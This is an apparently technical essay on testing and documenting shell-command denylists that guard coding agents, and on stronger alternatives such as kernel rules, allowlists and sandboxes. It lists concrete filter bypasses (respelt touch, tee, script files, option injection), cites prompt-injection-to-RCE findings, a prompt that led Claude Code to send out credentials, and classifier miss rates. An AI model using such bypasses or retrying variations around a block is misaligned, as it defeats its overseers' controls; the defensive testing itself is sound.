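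For a command filter, it is simpler to keep the two kinds of test separate. The tester can use an adaptive search to find new routes, add them to the grammar, and then run a random test with the grammar fixed. The rule of three applies to the random test.

### Two testers and the gaps they share

The overlap between two people's findings gives another estimate of how many gaps remain. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture because they mark the animals from one catch and count how many reappear in the next. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults a group of code inspectors missed.

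Suppose Ana finds 30 kinds of gap in a denylist and Ben, working separately, finds 24. They have 18 in common, so together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. Ana found 18 of Ben's 24, or 75 per cent. If she found the same share of all gaps, her 30 are 75 per cent of the total, which is therefore 40:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

An estimated 4 gaps remain. The usual margin of error is about 5 either way, so the total could plausibly range from the 36 already found to about 45.

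That margin accounts only for chance. The larger risk is that Ana and Ben think alike. Suppose there are really 60 gaps. If the two worked independently, we would expect them to share 30 × 24 / 60 = 12, and the formula would correctly give 60. But if both start with the same well-known programs, they might share 18, and the formula would give 40. That estimate is too low because the extra overlap comes from their similar habits rather than from a small total number of gaps.

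Differences in how hard the gaps are to find have the same effect, even if the testers never communicate, because both testers are likely to find the easy gaps and miss the obscure ones. If there were 60 more gaps that neither would think of, their findings and the estimate would be the same.

The estimate can also be too high. If Ana checks only spellings and Ben only programs, they will share few findings, which raises the estimate. For a useful result, the testers should search the same range of commands by different methods, such as a random generator and a person reading manuals. Two searches that rely on the same language model are likely to miss the same commands.

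Even an accurate count of defects doesn't measure risk. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

### Checking every command in a small grammar

If the set of commands is small enough, the tester can check all of them instead of a sample, as Pérez-Acle did with his miniature programs. An exhaustive check needs no 5 per cent allowance for an unlucky sample. If it finds no gap, it proves that the set contains none, provided that the oracle is correct, no result is undecided, and each command always does the same thing from the chosen starting state.

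The grammar in the worked test has 28 possible steps, 24 that create `mark` and 4 that are harmless, so it produces 28<sup>*k*</sup> commands with exactly *k* steps. The table shows how many commands there are up to each length and how many of them the repaired filter allows.

| Maximum steps | Commands | Allowed by the repaired filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2 |
| 2 | 812 | 6 |
| 3 | 22,764 | 14 |
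| 4 | 637,420 | 30 |
| 5 | 17,847,788 | 62 |

The filter allows only 62 of the 17.8 million commands because it refuses every step except `ls` and `pwd`. At a millisecond per check, it can process all the commands in about five hours. The tester then runs the 62 allowed commands, which takes about a minute at a second each. A random test of 3,000 commands would need a similar number of container runs or fewer, but would show only that the gap rate is probably below 0.1 per cent.

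Exhaustive checks soon become impractical because each additional step multiplies the number of commands by 28. A short argument can sometimes extend the result to longer commands. If the repaired filter allows a whole command, it also allows each step on its own, because no part of the text contains a forbidden word or character. If the whole command creates `mark`, at least one of its steps can create the file on its own, because the harmless steps change nothing. Any gap in this grammar therefore contains a one-step gap, so checking the 28 single steps proves that the grammar contains no gap of any length.

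This argument depends on the filter's rules being simple text searches. It could fail if the filter's parser interprets a step differently depending on what comes before it, or if a larger grammar allows one step to prepare a file that a later step uses.

The proof still doesn't cover `tee`, which isn't in the grammar. If the tester adds `tee name < /dev/null` as another form of `simple`, the number of single steps rises from 28 to 34, and the tester finds the gap immediately by checking them.

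## How should the coverage boundary be mapped and stated?

Someone deciding whether to rely on the repaired touch filter needs to know which routes to `mark` it blocked in tests, which it let through, and which nobody tried. The coverage boundary separates the first group from the other two. A table can show which routes are in each group, and a short written statement can summarize the result for people who won't see the tests.

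### The coverage table

Each row of the table is an effect and each column is a route. The tester fills in a separate table for each combination of shell and host state, since both can change what a command does. Every cell holds one of four entries:

- "Proved" means that the filter has no gap in a bounded set of commands, which the cell names. The tester either checked every command in the set or used an argument that covers them all.
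- "No gap in *n* tests" means that a random sample contained no gap. The number *n* counts only commands that cause the effect by that route, because the others test nothing.
- "Gap" comes with the smallest command that demonstrates it.
- "Not tested" covers everything else.

The repaired filter rejects any command that contains "touch", `>`, "cp" or a double quotation mark. Suppose it runs on two machines. Machine A uses the dash shell, and every script file on it comes from a command the filter has checked. Machine B uses Bash, and its users also have an editing tool whose changes the filter doesn't check. The test counts below are invented, but this filter does have the gaps described.

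Machine A:

| Effect | `touch`, respelt | Redirection | Another program | Script file | Any other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file named `mark` appears | gap: `to\uch mark` | no gap in 3,000 tests | gap: `tee mark` | proved for the worked grammar | not tested |
| A file with another name appears | gap: `to\uch note` | no gap in 200 tests | gap: `tee note` | not tested | not tested |

Machine B:

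| Effect | `touch`, respelt | Redirection | Another program | Script file | Any other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file named `mark` appears | gap: `to\uch mark` | no gap in 3,000 tests | gap: `tee mark` | gap: `sh job` | not tested |
| A file with another name appears | not tested | not tested | gap: `tee note` | gap: `sh job` | not tested |

The shell removes the backslash from `to\uch`, just as it removes quotation marks. The earlier `tee` example doesn't need `< /dev/null`, because `tee` creates the file before it reads any input.

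A cell can have more than one kind of evidence. For example, the filter refuses every respelling of `touch` in the worked grammar, which would justify "proved". The cell instead records the one gap found outside the grammar, because that gap matters more to anyone relying on the filter.

The shrunken command determines the column. A script containing `tee mark` shrinks to `tee mark`, so it belongs under "another program". On machine B, `sh job` gets its own entry because the editing tool can write `> mark` into `job`, and the filter would have refused that text if it had seen it.

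The last column always reads "not tested". The tester chose the other columns, so without this one the table would not account for routes that nobody thought of.

The filter's refusals carry over between machines because they depend only on the filter and the command's text. On a new machine, the tester needs to rerun only the commands that the filter allows. For the worked grammar with up to five steps, that is 62 of 17.8 million commands.

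### Pairs on either side of the line

The tester can locate the boundary more precisely with pairs of nearly identical commands, one that the filter refuses and one that it allows. Running both without the filter shows whether it was right to refuse one and allow the other.

| Refused | Allowed | Which creates `mark`? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp /dev/null mark` | `cmp /dev/null mark` | the refused one | both verdicts right |
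| `touch mark` | `to\uch mark` | both | a gap |
| `echo touch` | `echo torch` | neither | a needless block |
| `tee cpmark` | `tee mark` | the allowed one | a needless block and a gap |

The `cmp` utility compares two files and creates nothing. In the last row, the filter blocks a command that would create only a file called `cpmark`, because the name contains "cp".

Shrinking produces such pairs as a by-product. When the filter refuses a simpler command, the test discards it, and the discarded command forms a pair with the final one.

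A tester can also use bisection to find pairs of neighbouring commands where the filter refuses one and allows the other. Suppose 16 small edits turn a refused command into an allowed one. The tester checks the version after eight edits, keeps the half whose two ends have different verdicts, and repeats. Four filter checks are enough to find a pair, and the tester needs to run only those two commands in a container. If the verdict changes several times across the 16 edits, this method finds just one of the changes.

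The sample commands in a Codex rule also work as pairs. In OpenAI's example, the command that should not match contains all the words of the rule's prefix, but not consecutively. Running `codex execpolicy check` prints the strictest decision for a given command and the rules that matched it. This gives the verdicts for a pair, but the tester still has to run both commands to see their effects.

Sometimes both commands in a pair fall on the same side of the boundary. Arch Linux's *sudoers*, the manual for the `sudo` rules file, describes an entry meant to let operators read one family of log files. The entry also permits a command that names a second, unrelated file, because its wildcard matches spaces. The manual replaces the wildcard with a regular expression that excludes white space, so the boundary separates the two commands as the administrator intended.

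### Which constructs the generator produced

Grammar coverage measures how many of a grammar's alternatives a test has used. The worked grammar has 18. The rarest, the two spellings of `touch`, each appear in 1 of every 12 single-step commands, so a run of 1,000 commands will almost certainly use all 18. Even at 100 per cent coverage, the filter still allows `tee mark`. Coverage compares the generator only with its own grammar, so it can reveal a broken generator but not a route missing from the grammar.

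A list of constructs drawn from a source outside the test, such as the POSIX grammar or a filter's documentation, is a better measure of coverage. Anthropic names seven separators at which Claude Code splits a command into parts: `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and the line break. Of these, the worked grammar uses only the semicolon. OpenAI lists five features that stop Codex from splitting a script: redirection, substitution, environment variables, wildcards and control flow such as loops. Of these, the worked grammar has only redirection.

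Together the two lists contain 12 constructs, and the worked test used two of them. The tester should add the other ten to the generator or record them as "not tested". Combinations also matter, because a filter may handle loops and quoted names separately but fail on a quoted name inside a loop. The 12 constructs form 66 pairs, few enough to count in a log of the run. As before, a construct counts as tested only if it appeared in a command that created the file.

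### Deleting and weakening rules

Mutation testing of a denylist changes one rule at a time, by deleting or narrowing it, and checks whether the tests report a new gap. For the repaired filter, the 28 single steps of the worked grammar give these results:

| Change to the list | New gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "touch" | 2 | `touch mark` |
| Delete `>` | 4 | `> mark` |
| Delete "cp" | 2 | `cp /dev/null mark` |
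| Delete the double quotation mark | 3 | `to"uch" mark` |
| Narrow "touch" to "touch mark" | 1 | `touch ./mark` |
| Narrow `>` to `>` and a space | 0 | none |
| Narrow "cp" to "cp /dev/null" | 0 | none |

The tests detect all four deletions but miss two of the three narrower rules. The generator always puts a space after `>` and copies from `/dev/null`, so the narrow rules block the same generated commands as the broad ones. But the narrow rules would allow `>mark` and `cp note mark`. Deleting whole rules would not have exposed either weakness in the generator. Varying the spacing and the source file would fix them.

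A change can also go unnoticed because another rule covers the same commands. For wildcards and basic regular expressions, a program can check for this by converting both versions of the list to finite automata and searching for a string that only one version blocks. If no such string exists, no test could have detected the change. If there is one, such as `>m`, the tester can try to extend it into a command that creates the file.

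Deleting a rule also shows how many harmless commands only that rule blocks. As an invented example, suppose the users' logs contain 2,000 harmless commands and the filter blocks 620 of them, or 31 per cent. If 410 of the 620 match only the `>` rule, deleting it would cut the rate to 10.5 per cent. The filter's author can weigh this reduction against the four gaps that the deletion would open.

### A coverage statement

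Suppose the documentation for the repaired filter contains the claim that it "blocks all file creation". The table compares this claim with a full coverage statement that uses the invented figures above.

| Part | Full statement | What "blocks all file creation" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | An ordinary file named `mark` exists in the scratch directory after the command has run. Directories, links and other file names are outside the claim. | Any file, anywhere |
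| Rule list | Version 4, with four rules, applied to the raw text by filter version 1.2. | Any version |
| Shell and host | Machine A with dash and machine B with Bash, both from the images of 1 October 2026. | Any machine |
| Threat | Slips by a cooperative user. The filter does not stop anyone who searches for a gap. | Accidents and attacks |
| Generator and budget | Every command in the worked grammar, plus 3,000 random redirections per machine that created `mark`. The filter refused every command in both sets that creates `mark`. | A proof, or very thorough tests |
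| Known gaps | `to\uch mark` and `tee mark` on both machines, and `sh job` on machine B. | None |
| Needless blocks | 620 of 2,000 harmless commands from the users' logs (31 per cent). | Few or none |
| Untested routes | Interpreters, editors, compilers, build files and schedulers. | None |
| Date | 7 October 2026. | Still true today |
| Void after | Any change to the rules, the filter, the shell, the installed programs, or the ways in which files reach the directory. | Never |

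The short claim is false because `tee note` creates a file. Limiting the claim to files named `mark` would not help, because `tee mark` also gets through. A short claim can be true if it describes the text that the filter matches, such as "refuses any command that contains 'touch', `>`, 'cp' or a double quotation mark". A reader can check this against the rules and will not mistake it for a promise about files.

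The line about the threat does the most to prevent misuse. Because the filter has three known gaps, it is useless against someone who has read the statement, but it may still catch most accidental mistakes. People who have to work behind the filter can use the needless-block rate to judge whether they will be tempted to switch it off. The list of untested routes can never be complete, but the next tester can start from it.

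A new parser voids the whole coverage statement, while other changes may void only part of it. Adding a rule to a pure denylist cannot open a gap, so the clean results still hold, but the needless-block rate has to be measured again. Removing a rule leaves the known gaps in place and voids the clean results that depended on it. Installing a program also voids clean results, because the program may add a way around the denylist.

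Parsers change. In late October 2026, *Permissions*, the settings page for the coding agent OpenCode, offered a new shell command scanner as an experimental option. By late November, OpenCode described its built-in scanner without any such option, so a tester who had examined the default scanner in October would have had to start again. OpenCode also applies the last matching rule instead of the strictest, so an "allow" rule added below a "deny" rule can open a gap. A coverage statement for OpenCode therefore has to give the order of the rules as well as their text.

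### What published statements admit

The `sudo` manual is frank about the limits of command filters. It says that permitting all commands and then excluding some is "generally not effective", because a user can copy a forbidden program to another name. It calls such restrictions "advisory at best" and says they need the support of a written policy. It also documents some gaps next to the rules that have them. For example, one sample entry lets a user change other people's passwords, and Arch Linux's copy of the manual adds that on some systems the entry also permits an option the administrator may not want.

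The manual reaches the same conclusion about environment variables, which can alter what a program does. It states that "it is not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables" and recommends the default setting, which starts each command with a new, minimal set of variables. It gives no measure of how much a subtractive rule still catches, which an administrator worried only about accidents would want to know.

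MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the general problem as *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The entry advises developers not to "rely exclusively on detecting disallowed inputs" and to use such lists only to notice suspicious activity. It also warns testers that common attacks may fail where minor variations succeed, which is a good reason to test pairs. GCVE's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*, a page of a public vulnerability database, counted 451 published vulnerabilities of this type by September 2026. That count includes only what people found and reported, so it is weak evidence of how common the weakness is.

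MITRE's definition of an incomplete denylist does not specify what a list must cover to be complete. Unless the forbidden effect and the machine are specified, nearly every denylist that allows ordinary work counts as incomplete, even one that does everything its author wanted. The label is useful for describing a particular vulnerability, where the forbidden effect is known, but it is a poor way to judge a whole list.

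Documentation for coding agents often describes a rule by its purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic described a sample Claude Code configuration as blocking `git push`, the command that sends a project's changes to another copy of the project. By late October the rule was much the same, but Anthropic now described what it matches. The configuration refuses commands that begin with `git push`, and a push written another way does not match. OpenCode's page still introduces a similar rule as a way to "always block pushes", but it explains further down that shell rules compare raw command text.

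Anthropic now states in its documentation that a rule is not a security boundary. It calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and lists four kinds of variation that one such pattern misses. It also says that rules against reading a file do not apply to a script that opens the file itself, and it gives the versions in which some checks begin. For example, Claude Code checks the files that a `tee` command writes only from version 2.1.269 onwards. An administrator can therefore work out several parts of a coverage statement from the page, but not the test budget or the rate of needless blocks, which Anthropic does not publish there.

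OpenAI's page on Codex rules warns that the rules are experimental and may change. It says they cover commands that run outside the sandbox, and that Codex applies them to a complex script as a single command, without checking the commands inside it. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is fair for "allow" rules, because Codex will not approve a script merely because it contains an allowed command. The page does not explain the consequence for "forbidden" rules, where leaving those commands unchecked is not obviously cautious. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what Codex can technically do, which the sandbox limits, from when it must ask for permission.

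The clearest disclaimer can be on a page that few users read. OpenCode's *Security*, a policy for people who report vulnerabilities, says that the permission system helps users stay aware of the agent's actions and is "not designed to provide security isolation". The permissions page, where an administrator writes the rules, contains no such sentence.

Institutions that deploy these tools have begun to write their own statements. University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, has a table of what each control governs, how the software enforces it and whether users can override it. It calls an administrator's deny rule "absolute", which in context means that users cannot cancel the rule, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that no command gets past. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read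 almost any file on a computer whatever the settings, although the vendor's documentation said that users could restrict this. Duke gives a date and an observed effect, which is more than most vendors do, but others would also need a version number and a description of the test to repeat it.

### Publishing known gaps

One objection to publishing a list of known gaps is that attackers can use it to get past the filter. The objection is strongest when a popular product has an unrepaired gap, because a working command saves attackers from having to find one and may reach people who would never have searched.

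However, the search is cheap (Chen and Lin spent $25 in model fees on theirs), so leaving the results unpublished would do little to hinder a determined attacker. It would do more harm to people who rely on the filter, because they may leave a sandbox off or give an agent access to files they would otherwise have withheld. They can act on a warning that the filter does not reliably prevent an effect without seeing the command itself.

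This suggests publishing in stages. The tester first sends the smallest example to the maintainers and agrees with them on a date to publish it. If users can protect themselves in the meantime, the tester or the maintainers can immediately announce the effect and the general type of bypass. They publish the exact command after the repair, and other developers can then add it to their own tests.

Maintainers may decline to fix a gap. If the permission system was never meant to provide isolation, as is the case under OpenCode's policy, they can reasonably treat the gap as a known limit. The case for telling users promptly is then stronger, because there is no fix to wait for. OpenCode also rejects security reports written by AI and bans anyone who submits one, so a tester who found a gap with a language model should reproduce it by hand and write the report personally.

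How much to disclose about gaps in a private denylist depends on the threat named in the coverage statement. If the filter guards only against slips, its author can give every user the full list of gaps, since none of them is looking for a way through. If the filter is meant to stop an adversary, a known gap means it has already failed, and secrecy only delays the gap's discovery. The author can keep the exact commands out of a public repository while fixing the gaps, but should still state publicly that they exist and which effects they allow.

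## What can other designs guarantee?

An author who cannot close a gap in a filter's text rules can still prevent the effect when the command runs. Programs on a Unix-like system write to the disk through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can check each request and refuse it. The impossibility results are about predicting from a command's text whether such a request will ever come, so they do not apply to the kernel's check when the request arrives.

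In the earlier example `P; > mark`, P only calculates. Suppose the kernel blocks the creation of a file named `mark` in the scratch directory. If P ends, the shell tries to create the file and the kernel blocks it. If P runs forever, the shell never tries to create the file, so there is nothing to block. In both cases the kernel enforces the rule without blocking anything harmless, and nobody has to work out whether P halts. The host state is no longer a problem either, because when a user runs `sh job`, the kernel checks whatever requests the file's current contents produce.

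This also shortens the list of things to forbid. `touch mark`, `> mark`, `tee mark` and the earlier Python command all use a system call that opens `mark` and creates it if it is missing. `mv note mark` uses one that renames a file instead, and other system calls create links and directories. A rule has to cover all of these, but a kernel has only a few hundred system calls, whereas anyone can write another program.

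### What monitors and static checks can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it checks a program's steps and stops the program just before a forbidden one. The rule must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
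3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties, and "no step creates `mark`" is one. Basin et al. (2012) point out that many rules that depend on a program's history are also safety properties. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and a monitor can enforce this by recording whether a read has happened. A rule against leaking a secret fails the first condition, because it depends on what the program would have done with a different secret.

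A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a program may be required to update a file named `log` at least every ten seconds. The monitor can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing, so stopping the program guarantees that it will miss a deadline.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static checks, which accept or reject a program before it runs. A static check can enforce a rule exactly only if an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it obeys the rule. Otherwise the check has to enforce a stricter rule. For example, it could ensure that programs eventually stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps, but it would reject harmless programs that take longer. A monitor can enforce a ban on writing to a disk's boot sector, the area that a computer reads when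 it starts, by stopping a program when it is about to write there, but no static check can enforce that ban exactly.

Hamlen and colleagues write that a control may fail because it lacks information or because it lacks the computing power to use what it has. A text filter has both problems, since it doesn't receive the host state and cannot solve the halting problem. The kernel receives the file name in the request and only has to compare it with the rule.

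They also describe a third method, which changes programs before running them and can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose programs must behave as if a secret file did not exist. A rewriting tool can alter each program so that directory listings leave the file out. The tool doesn't have to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file. A container without the file has the same effect without changing any program.

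Schneider's result depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet. The monitor must be able to stop the program, the program must not be able to alter the monitor, and every relevant step must reach it. Whoever writes the rule must also identify every way of performing the forbidden act. Denylist authors face the same problem, and moving the check into the kernel reduces it but does not remove it. For example, a rule that covers opening files but not renaming them would miss `mv note mark`.

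### A small allowlist

An allowlist over a small grammar accepts only commands whose form its author has examined, and refuses everything else, including text it cannot parse. Suppose the accepted commands are `ls`, `pwd`, and `cat` followed by one name made of lower-case letters. None of these creates a file, so the filter is complete for `mark`. It refuses `> mark` and `to\uch mark` because they don't fit the grammar, so its author didn't have to anticipate either. The grammar excludes every character with a special meaning to the shell, which leaves little room for the filter and the shell to interpret a command differently.

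The guarantee still depends on `ls`, `pwd` and `cat` being the standard programs, which starting a new shell with a fixed `PATH` helps to ensure. But the filter is very restrictive. It rejects `cat report.txt` because the filename contains a full stop, and nobody can edit, compile or test anything through it.

Allowlists in coding agents are usually looser, and name programs without specifying their arguments. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes three popular agents in which pre-approved programs accepted arguments that could start other programs. Blocking such arguments one at a time creates a denylist inside the allowlist. The allowlist's author has to list the permitted arguments instead, which takes more work and allows fewer commands.

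Trail of Bits calls allowlists of "safe" commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". That criticism is fair for allowlists that don't restrict a command's arguments, but not for a grammar that fixes both the programs that can run and the arguments they can take.

Users also write allowlists that permit almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic gives figures of 5 per cent for rules that allow any command and a further 43 per cent for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

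### Calling programs without a shell

Software can start a program without a shell by giving the operating system the program's path and a list of arguments. Nothing then expands variables, removes quotation marks or redirects output, so the call `["/bin/echo", ">", "mark"]` prints `> mark` and creates no file.

The program therefore receives exactly the words that the filter checked, but this doesn't limit what the program can do with them. The call `["/bin/cp", "/dev/null", "mark"]` still creates the file, and a call that starts `sh` brings back everything the design was meant to avoid.

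A program can also mistake data for an option. Suppose a tool sorts a file for an agent by running `["/usr/bin/sort", name]`, and the agent supplies `-omark` as the name. The `sort` utility interprets this as the option `-o`, which sets the output file, followed by the filename `mark`, so it creates `mark`. Trail of Bits recommends putting `--` before supplied text. With `["/usr/bin/sort", "--", name]`, the utility looks for an input file called `-omark` and reports that there is none.

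The company also recommends giving each permitted operation its own handler, which checks the input and builds the call. It rates this design above a list of safe programs but below a sandbox. The agent can't use pipes, loops or any operation without a handler.

### Confinement by the operating system

The simplest kernel check uses file permissions. A process can create a file in a directory only if it has permission to write to that directory. If an agent's commands run under a user account without this permission, none of them can create `mark`, however they are spelt and whichever programs they use. This guarantee holds only if the account has no administrator rights and does not own the directory, since an owner can restore the permission. It also requires that no service with greater rights create files on the account's behalf.

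This rule also blocks `> note`, because the permission applies to the whole directory. Some operating systems accept rules based on a file's path, which can block only `mark`. Linux's seccomp, which restricts system calls, cannot distinguish `mark` from `note`, because it can check the numbers in a call but not the text of a file name.

A container gives processes their own view of the file system, but they still share the host's kernel. If the administrator leaves the real scratch directory out of that view, a command can create `mark` only in the container's private files. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a fault in that kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. Both protections depend on the container or virtual machine software having no exploitable fault, and on the administrator having shared only the intended directories.

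But an agent has to change some files to be useful, and the boundary offers no protection inside the shared directories. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that Cowork, the company's agent for office work, could still damage the folder the user has shared with it if it were compromised. Cowork can limit the damage by letting the agent write files but not delete them.

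The same article reports that well-tested isolation software held up, while parts that Anthropic built itself failed. In one case, a network control checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it, so files could leave through an approved service. Anthropic has since fixed this, and now advises developers to treat approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there. In three other cases, code from a project ran before the user agreed to trust the project, and so before the protection began.

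Confinement is most valuable when the instructions look legitimate. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code with instructions to read stored credentials and send them out. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had supplied the instructions, there was little for a check for unauthorised behaviour to detect. Blocking access to the credentials or the network would still have prevented the leak.

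### Running first and deciding afterwards

A system can also run a command and inspect what it changed before making the changes permanent. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for a proposed shell that accepts requests in ordinary language. An overlay file system puts a command's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files alone. If the layer contains `mark` when the command ends, the system can discard the layer. The system can therefore tell `> mark` from `touch -c mark` without predicting what either command will do.

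The drawback is that other programs cannot use the new files until the system accepts them, and each waiting layer slows file access. Gyawali and colleagues therefore propose the reverse approach, in which changes take effect at once and the system keeps the old versions. This lets a user undo a mistake much later, but it no longer prevents `mark` from appearing. Neither approach can take back a message sent to another machine, so their design blocks outside communication unless the user permits it.

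### Over-approximating the effects

A static analysis can guarantee that a script has no forbidden effects if it may overestimate the script's effects but never misses one. Let *E*(*p*) be the effects that script *p* can have and *A* the effects that the user permits. The analysis calculates a set *Ê*(*p*) that is certain to contain *E*(*p*). It accepts the script only if *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *A*, which implies that *E*(*p*) ⊆ *A*.

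For `mark`, the analysis could track which file names each script might create, as in these examples.

| Script | Names it might create | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `> note` | `note` | accept |
| `if test -e a; then n=note; else n=list; fi; > $n` | `note` or `list` | accept |
| `P; > mark` | `mark` | refuse |
| `read n; > $n` | any name | refuse |

The analysis can accept the second script without determining which branch will run, because both are harmless. It rejects the third even if P never ends. In the fourth, the name comes from the user's input, so the analysis has to treat it as harmful.

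*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes this approach for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files, and the analysis checks that its scripts can do nothing more. The package doesn't include commands that the language model writes later, so Metere adds a check on each request the model makes.

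This guarantee needs a sound analysis of each language. It also needs a specification of each program that a script starts, as does a proof that a denylist is complete. If a specification is missing, the analysis has to reject the script. Metere tested the software with 53 unit tests and demonstrated it on a sample skill, but these don't show how many useful scripts would pass the analysis.

### What the controls cost in use

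The designs differ greatly in how much harmless work they stop. The table assumes that `note` doesn't yet exist and that the static analysis has a full specification of `touch`.

| Command | Small allowlist | Read-only directory | Kernel rule against `mark` | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `> mark` | refused | creation fails | creation fails | refused |
| `touch -c mark` | refused | runs | runs | runs |
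| `> note` | refused | creation fails | runs | runs |
| `sh job`, where `job` contains `ls` | refused | runs | runs | runs only if the analysis can read `job` |

Most published measurements of interrupted work concern permission requests. Chen and Lin cite a 93 per cent approval rate for these requests, which comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's article on containment attributes the figure to usage data, but neither page gives the number of requests or users it is based on. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97 per cent.

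Anthropic has also tested people's attention directly, in a coding study where 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but the result is still much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate is.

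Anthropic's alternative to asking the user is auto mode, in which a language model classifies actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to just 89.6 per cent. Two layers add less protection than their separate success rates suggest if they tend to miss the same commands.

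In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. If these errors were independent, a session of 200 harmless actions would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one needless block. Auto mode also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

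*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account on besthub.dev, reports an outside test with much worse results. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8 per cent) and missed 81 per cent of the harmful ones. The tests varied how specific the instructions were, and a language model did much of the labelling, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. They still suggest that a refusal rate measured on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

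Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox, which confines commands at the operating-system level, reduced permission requests by 84 per cent, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. It doesn't report how often the sandbox blocked something a task needed. It does say that sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability. Cowork used a virtual machine, and when that failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic fixed this by moving part of the agent outside the virtual machine. Companies' security software also couldn't inspect what happened inside it.

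### Permission by default

The preference for listing what is allowed is much older than coding agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, which they say E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion".

Their main argument is that a designer's mistakes are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. Users who need something the allowlist omits will be refused and complain, so the designer soon learns of the mistake. When a denylist omits something dangerous, everything keeps working and the omission may go unnoticed. The touch filter's author could use it for years without discovering that it allows `tee mark`.

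Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A kernel rule can do this for files, while a text filter checks only the initial command. Saltzer and Schroeder also ask for controls that are easy to use correctly, and an allowlist that constantly interrupts its users does badly by that standard. They present the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs a reason.

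### The best case for keeping a denylist

Saltzer and Schroeder do not count a mechanism as protection if it prevents mistakes but a user can deliberately bypass it. They still call such mechanisms "often essential", because careful design can make accidental bypass very unlikely. A denylist that guards a cooperative user against slips is a mechanism of this kind.

A denylist can also refuse a command before any of it runs. Given `mv note old; touch mark`, the touch filter refuses the whole line, so `note` keeps its name. A kernel rule against `mark` stops the second step only after the first has renamed `note`. Hamlen and colleagues mention that monitors may detect a violation late, leaving someone to undo a half-finished job.

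A filter can also tell the user which rule blocked a command and what to do instead, whereas the kernel typically returns "Permission denied". This helps coding agents, which may otherwise try one variation after another. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer method and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to the user. The software around a denylist could do the same.

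Finally, a denylist is easy to add to other controls. Matching a few patterns takes almost no time, and Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all of their separate rules. Likewise, a text filter placed in front of a sandbox can refuse more commands, but it cannot make the sandbox allow anything new. The filter may also help where the sandbox has to be permissive. For example, if a task needs to create files in the scratch directory and the machine has only directory-wide permissions, a text rule can still catch the usual ways of creating `mark`.

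These benefits come from short rules against frequent mistakes. The rule against `>` caused most of the needless blocks in the invented logs. Once the kernel prevents the creation of `mark`, that rule is unnecessary and still interrupts ordinary work, so the administrator should delete it.
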